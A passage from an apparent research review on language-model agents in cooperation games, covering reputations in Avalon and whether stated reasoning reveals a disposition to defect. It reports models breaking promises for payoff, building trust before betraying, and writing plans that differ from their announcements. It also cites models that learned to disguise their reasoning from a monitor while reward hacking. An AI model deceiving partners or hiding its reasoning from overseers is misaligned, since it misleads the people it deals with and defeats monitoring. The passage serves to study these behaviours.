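| Game | Without ratings | With ratings |
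|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, all partners | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, inconsistent partners | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Stag Hunt, all partners | 0.52 | 0.81 |

The inconsistent partners cooperated either 15% or 85% of the time. In the Stag Hunt, a player does best by cooperating with a cooperator but can get a smaller, safe payoff by acting alone. Across the two games, the ratings reduced the gap between the model's payoff and the best possible one by 42% to 77%.

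These partners followed a script whatever the model did, so they had no reason to hide their character. Recognising such a partner doesn't necessarily encourage cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, unlike the Stag Hunt, the best reply to a partner whose moves don't depend on the model's is to defect every round, however often that partner cooperates.

### Reputations among identical agents

Reputation can influence which partners agents choose even when it gives no information about those partners' present intentions. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) had five copies of GPT-5.1 play 50 consecutive games of the board game Avalon. Three players are good and two are secretly evil. In each round, a leader proposes a team for a mission, the players discuss it and vote, and an evil player on the team can secretly sabotage the mission.

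All roles were revealed after each game, and the agents wrote notes about one another to use later. Ellawela counted the favourable words in these notes over the first 20 games. In the next 30 games, the two agents with the best reputations joined approved teams 46% more often than the two with the worst. The difference was 38% when he excluded cases in which leaders chose themselves.

But the computer dealt the roles at random before every game, so a good reputation from earlier games was no evidence of which side a player was now on. The five agents were also the same model, so their reputations probably depended a lot on which roles they had drawn. Some agents saw the problem, and one warned that "anchoring off past games can be a trap" if a trusted player was now on the evil side.

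In their notes, the agents called one player, Bob, "straightforward" 27 times after games in which he was good and never after games in which he was evil. They wrote these notes after learning his role, so the notes are not evidence that they could tell good play from evil play during a game.

Evil players could also build trust within a game by letting early missions succeed. They did this in 9 of 12 games when the model had more time to reason, compared with 27 of 76 when it had little. The samples are small, but the results fit the theory that a calculating player imitates a cooperator until betrayal is to its advantage. The results are evidence of skill at deception but not of a tendency to deceive, because the rules assigned these players to the evil side.

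### Does stated reasoning reveal a disposition?

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. If that text accurately described how they decide, a partner who could read it would have something close to the transparency Gauthier imagined.

Reading a model's reasoning would have warned of relatively few betrayals in the one-shot promise games. Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises. For most models, the majority of explanations either ignored the promise or mentioned it without acknowledging that the model was breaking it. The researchers conclude that the models mostly pursued their payoffs without reflecting on the promise. However, the prompt asked for only brief reasoning, so a model may have noticed that it was breaking a promise and not mentioned it.

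The private plans in the ten-round games were much more revealing. In the games where models broke the most announcements, more than 90% of the breaches already appeared in the plan. The prompt asked each agent both what it intended to do and what it would tell the others, so any difference was easy to see. Shi and colleagues also showed agents their own plans again before they announced and before they acted, so a plan may have helped to cause the deception as well as reveal it. But when GPT-5.2 played a game in which somebody has to volunteer to bear a cost, its plans predicted only 4.5% of its broken announcements.

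Stated reasoning may be more useful for explaining why an agent cooperates. In *CoopEval*, models that cooperated under one of the four arrangements mostly said that cooperating was the best way to maximise their own points. This matches their conduct, since the same models defected without the arrangement. A partner who read this reasoning would learn that the cooperation depended on the arrangement and might end with it.

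The agents in these experiments had little reason to disguise their private plans, because no partner could read them. If partners could read the plans and refuse to deal with anyone who intended to defect, a defector would gain by writing a cooperative plan and then ignoring it. Training can also make written reasoning less revealing. Shi cites earlier work in which models trained against a monitor that read their reasoning learned to disguise it while still exploiting flaws in how they were rewarded.
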